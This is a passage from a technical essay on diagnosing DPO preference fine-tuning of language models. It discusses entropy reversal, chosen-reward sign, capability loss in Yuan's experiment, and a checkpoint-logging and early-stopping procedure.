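How much flattening matters depends on the sampling settings. Shi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, and only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold at least 75% of the probability. Suppose the remaining 40% in the example is spread over 40 tokens at 1% each. If the sampler applies the temperature before this cutoff, as is common, the chosen token's share rises to 83%. That exceeds 75%, so the sampler drops all the others, and the model would write the chosen token every time despite the flattening.

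A reversal in entropy isn't always harmful either. If the rival in the example is a better word than the chosen one, the late stage is an improvement. The earlier policy that settled on one correct method for a mathematics problem would also have low entropy, even though it solved the problem more often. Entropy can show that the model has become more certain, but not whether it favors the right output.

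The evidence is also stronger for the reversal than for the shrinking total. Shi and colleagues saw the reversal again in a 35B model trained on their private dataset, where entropy and win probability fell together after 500 steps in some DPO and IPO runs. In a 7B model trained on the same data, win probability improved when entropy began to rise again. The total probability of the top ten tokens did not shrink in either experiment, although both included hinge-loss runs.

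They call both signs strong predictors of declining performance, but they support this by comparing plotted curves. They don't report how often stopping at the reversal would have picked a good checkpoint, or how often entropy fell without a loss of quality. They suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold but don't say what the threshold should be.

The reversal may occur because lost probability tends to go to responses the model already gives high probability, which Ren and Sutherland call the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) measures this by recording the model's most likely token at each position in a fixed response, given the text before it. During DPO, the probability of this sequence of top tokens rose, while the probabilities of the chosen response and of unseen responses fell. The sequence may not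 be fluent, because each top token is predicted from the fixed text rather than from the previous top tokens.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) measured the average log-probability of several types of response on 500 examples every 100 training updates. Under DPO, all the response types became less likely, and the rejected responses and their close variants fell furthest. The top tokens gained the lost probability, a shift that measuring only the chosen and rejected responses would have missed.

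### The sign of the chosen reward

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* offers the simpler rule of judging checkpoints by whether the implicit reward of the chosen responses is positive, not by the margin or preference accuracy. The study trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer-service requests with software tools. Its 161 preference pairs came from points where successful and failed attempts at the same task took different actions.

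The study tried 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and training length on the 375 tasks of tau2-bench, a test for customer-service agents, but gives figures for only three of them:

| Training steps | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best average score of the 16 |
| 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
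| 150 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

Preference accuracy doesn't identify the better models here, because the worst model has the highest accuracy. The worst model also has the largest margin, so choosing the model with the largest margin would fail too. But if a smaller margin counts as better, the margin separates these three models as well as the chosen reward does. The two worse models also trained for longer, one of them at a higher learning rate, so over-training could explain both the negative rewards and the poor results.

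The study reports no correlation across the 16 combinations and no error bars. Its best model scored 0.355, compared with 0.338 for the same system without DPO. This difference probably overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the best of 16 models using scores on the same tasks that supplied the training data.

A chosen reward of zero is also an arbitrary threshold for many other runs. According to the KL identity, the chosen reward should be negative after SFT on the chosen responses, even if the answers improve. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K run without prior SFT, the chosen likelihood fell but accuracy rose by six points. A negative chosen reward is a good reason to test a model that uses tools, but not enough reason to reject it.

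### A steady chosen likelihood and a lost ability

A model can also get much worse at a task when the chosen likelihood hardly changes, as Qwen3.5-4B did on one of three tasks in Yuan's experiment. Yuan used a per-token version of DPO with an added SFT term, and set both $\beta$ and the SFT term's weight to 0.5. Yuan did eight LoRA runs of 180 steps, each with a different random seed.

The 647 preference pairs were all about company filings with the US financial regulator. In 447 of them, the chosen response was a detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without the numbers, dates and section references. The other 200 paired a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

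The three test tasks had 160 items each. For extraction, the model had to read a passage and find the company's stock symbol, the section and the date. For the JSON task, it had to write a tool call in a fixed format. For routing, it had to give a query one of five labels. The preference pairs included tool calls but no examples of extraction or routing.

| | Extraction | JSON | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
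| Accuracy before DPO (%) | 97.50 | 98.75 | 93.75 |
| Accuracy after DPO (%) | 96.95 | 95.23 | 63.59 |
| Change (points) | −0.55 | −3.52 | −30.16 |
| 90% interval across seeds (points) | −2.1 to +1.0 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −35.7 to −24.7 |
| Change in log-probability of correct answers (nats per token) | −0.15 | −1.04 | −1.47 |

Yuan decided in advance to count an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for its change lay entirely within five points of zero. This standard is stricter than finding no significant drop, which could happen because the test was too small. Extraction met the standard. JSON narrowly missed it because a second interval, which accounted for the choice of test items, reached −5.3 points. Routing declined in the runs for every seed.

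Two of the eight runs repeated pilot experiments that Yuan had already seen. Without those two, the results are almost the same, with changes of −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points. Yuan's plan has no independent timestamp, but routing's 30-point loss is too large for the choice of analysis to matter much.

The likelihood of correct task answers was a better guide to harm than the chosen likelihood, since it fell most on the task that lost the most accuracy. An average token in a correct answer kept about 86% of its probability in extraction, 35% in JSON and 23% in routing. But the drops in likelihood didn't match the drops in accuracy well, because JSON lost almost as much log-probability as routing but far less accuracy. The model always output its most likely token in these tests, so a correct token could lose much of its probability without changing the answer, as long as no other token became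 more likely than it.

Even the direction in which likelihood changes can mislead about whether a model is improving. Yuan's results for each seed imply that average JSON accuracy rose from 91.9% at step 20 to 95.2% at the end. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the correct answers fell by 0.22 nats per token.

Comparing correct answers with plausible wrong ones may work better. For extraction, Yuan also measured the likelihood of answers with the wrong section or company. Their log-likelihood fell by 0.34 to 0.47 nats per token, compared with 0.10 to 0.23 for correct answers. Correct answers therefore became more likely relative to these wrong ones, which is consistent with the preserved accuracy. Yuan didn't make the same comparison for routing, so it is unclear whether it would have detected the damage there.

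The final accuracy also doesn't show how routing errors changed during training. Accuracy had already dropped to 85.2% by step 20, reached 58.7% when the margin was about 3, and then partly recovered. At the low point, 19.6% of answers used labels the model had made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and 21.7% used a valid but wrong label. By the end, the share with made-up labels had fallen to 10.6%, while the share with valid but wrong labels had risen to 25.8%.

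An overly strict scorer can make training look harmful when it isn't. At the same stage of training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching, because the model often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Once Yuan's scorer accepted such variants, accuracy was 98.8%.

Yuan's results also weaken the case for using the sign of the chosen reward. Yuan trained with the model's weights compressed to four bits each, and the average chosen reward (before multiplying by $\beta$) ended at +0.052 in that format, but at the −0.028 reported earlier with the uncompressed model. The tool-calling study also trained with four-bit weights, so its value of +0.03 might have been negative with an uncompressed model.

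A steady chosen likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. The experiment can't show what caused the damage, because Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term. That term trained the model mostly on long analyses, which could itself have hurt performance on a task that needs a short label. Yuan suggests that routing got worse because its format was so unlike the preferred style, but three tasks are too few to test this. The study also covers only one small model and synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart.

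### A procedure for a run with a falling chosen likelihood

These results suggest that before training, the developer should set aside about 500 preference pairs, 500 prompts like those the model will be used on, and a test for each ability that training must not damage. Some tests should cover tasks that don't appear in the preference data. For tasks with exact answers, the developer should pair each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The starting model's scores on all of this are the baseline.

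During training, the developer should log these quantities every 50 to 100 steps:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, summed and per token | Whether the margin comes from raising one response or suppressing the other |
| The median and lowest tenth of changes in chosen log-probability | Whether all chosen responses fell a little or a few fell a lot |
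| Log-probability of the stop token after chosen responses | Whether answers are likely to get longer |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens | A reversal or a flattening |
| Share of positions where the chosen response's token is the likeliest | Whether other tokens have overtaken it |
| Log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers on the protected tasks | Whether correct answers are losing ground |

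The spread of changes across chosen responses matters because an average fall of 2 nats could mean that every response lost 2, or that one in ten lost 20 and the rest did not change. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* reports that the likelihood of a significant portion of chosen responses fell severely after one epoch of DPO.

At each saved checkpoint, the developer should also sample answers using the same settings and numerical precision as in deployment, because none of these numbers can replace generated answers. A judge can then compare them with the starting model's answers, with a correction for length. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a change of less than about four points could easily be chance. Reading a few dozen answers will catch invented labels, mixed languages and scoring errors.

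Sampling several answers per prompt also helps. *Thomson* (2026) scores DPO checkpoints by the reward they can reach with different numbers of attempts, because average reward can rise while the best attainable reward falls. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time averages 50%, but with eight attempts it solves over 99% of them at least once. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems averages 60%, but extra attempts don't raise its score. A drop in the best attainable reward matters most if the developer plans further reinforcement learning, which needs some good answers to reinforce. In *Thomson*'s runs, DPO improved the scores on held-out tasks at every number of attempts.

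Developers can save checkpoints during training and score them later, or use a cheaper test. Early stopping is therefore possible even if nobody can monitor the win rate during training, which is the reason *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* gives for ruling it out. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) saved a checkpoint every 50 steps in its DPO runs and chose between them by accuracy on a development set. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the developer should confirm the choice on fresh prompts.

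The combination of likelihoods and sampled answers then determines what to do:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen likelihood falls, answers of similar length win more often, and protected tasks hold steady | Probability is moving to answers that are at least as good | Continue |
| Entropy reverses while scores keep rising | The model is settling on good answers | Continue, but score more often |
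| Entropy reverses and scores stall or drop | Other tokens have overtaken the chosen ones without any benefit | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| The top ten tokens' total shrinks and odd words appear in answers | The distribution has become too flat | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| The win rate rises only before correcting for length | The answers are mainly getting longer | Don't count it as progress; add a length correction |
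| Wrong answers gain on correct ones, or refusals turn into compliance | Probability is moving to answers with the opposite meaning | Stop and look for pairs with very similar responses |
| Chosen likelihood is steady but a protected task gets worse | Training is damaging an ability that the chosen responses don't measure | Stop and review the training data and the SFT term |

After stopping a run, a developer can sensibly try again with a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$, leaving everything else unchanged. If the damage disappears, the original run had probably moved the model too far from the reference model. If the damage returns at a similar KL divergence, the developer has a better reason to change the preference pairs or try a loss that helps keep the chosen responses likely.
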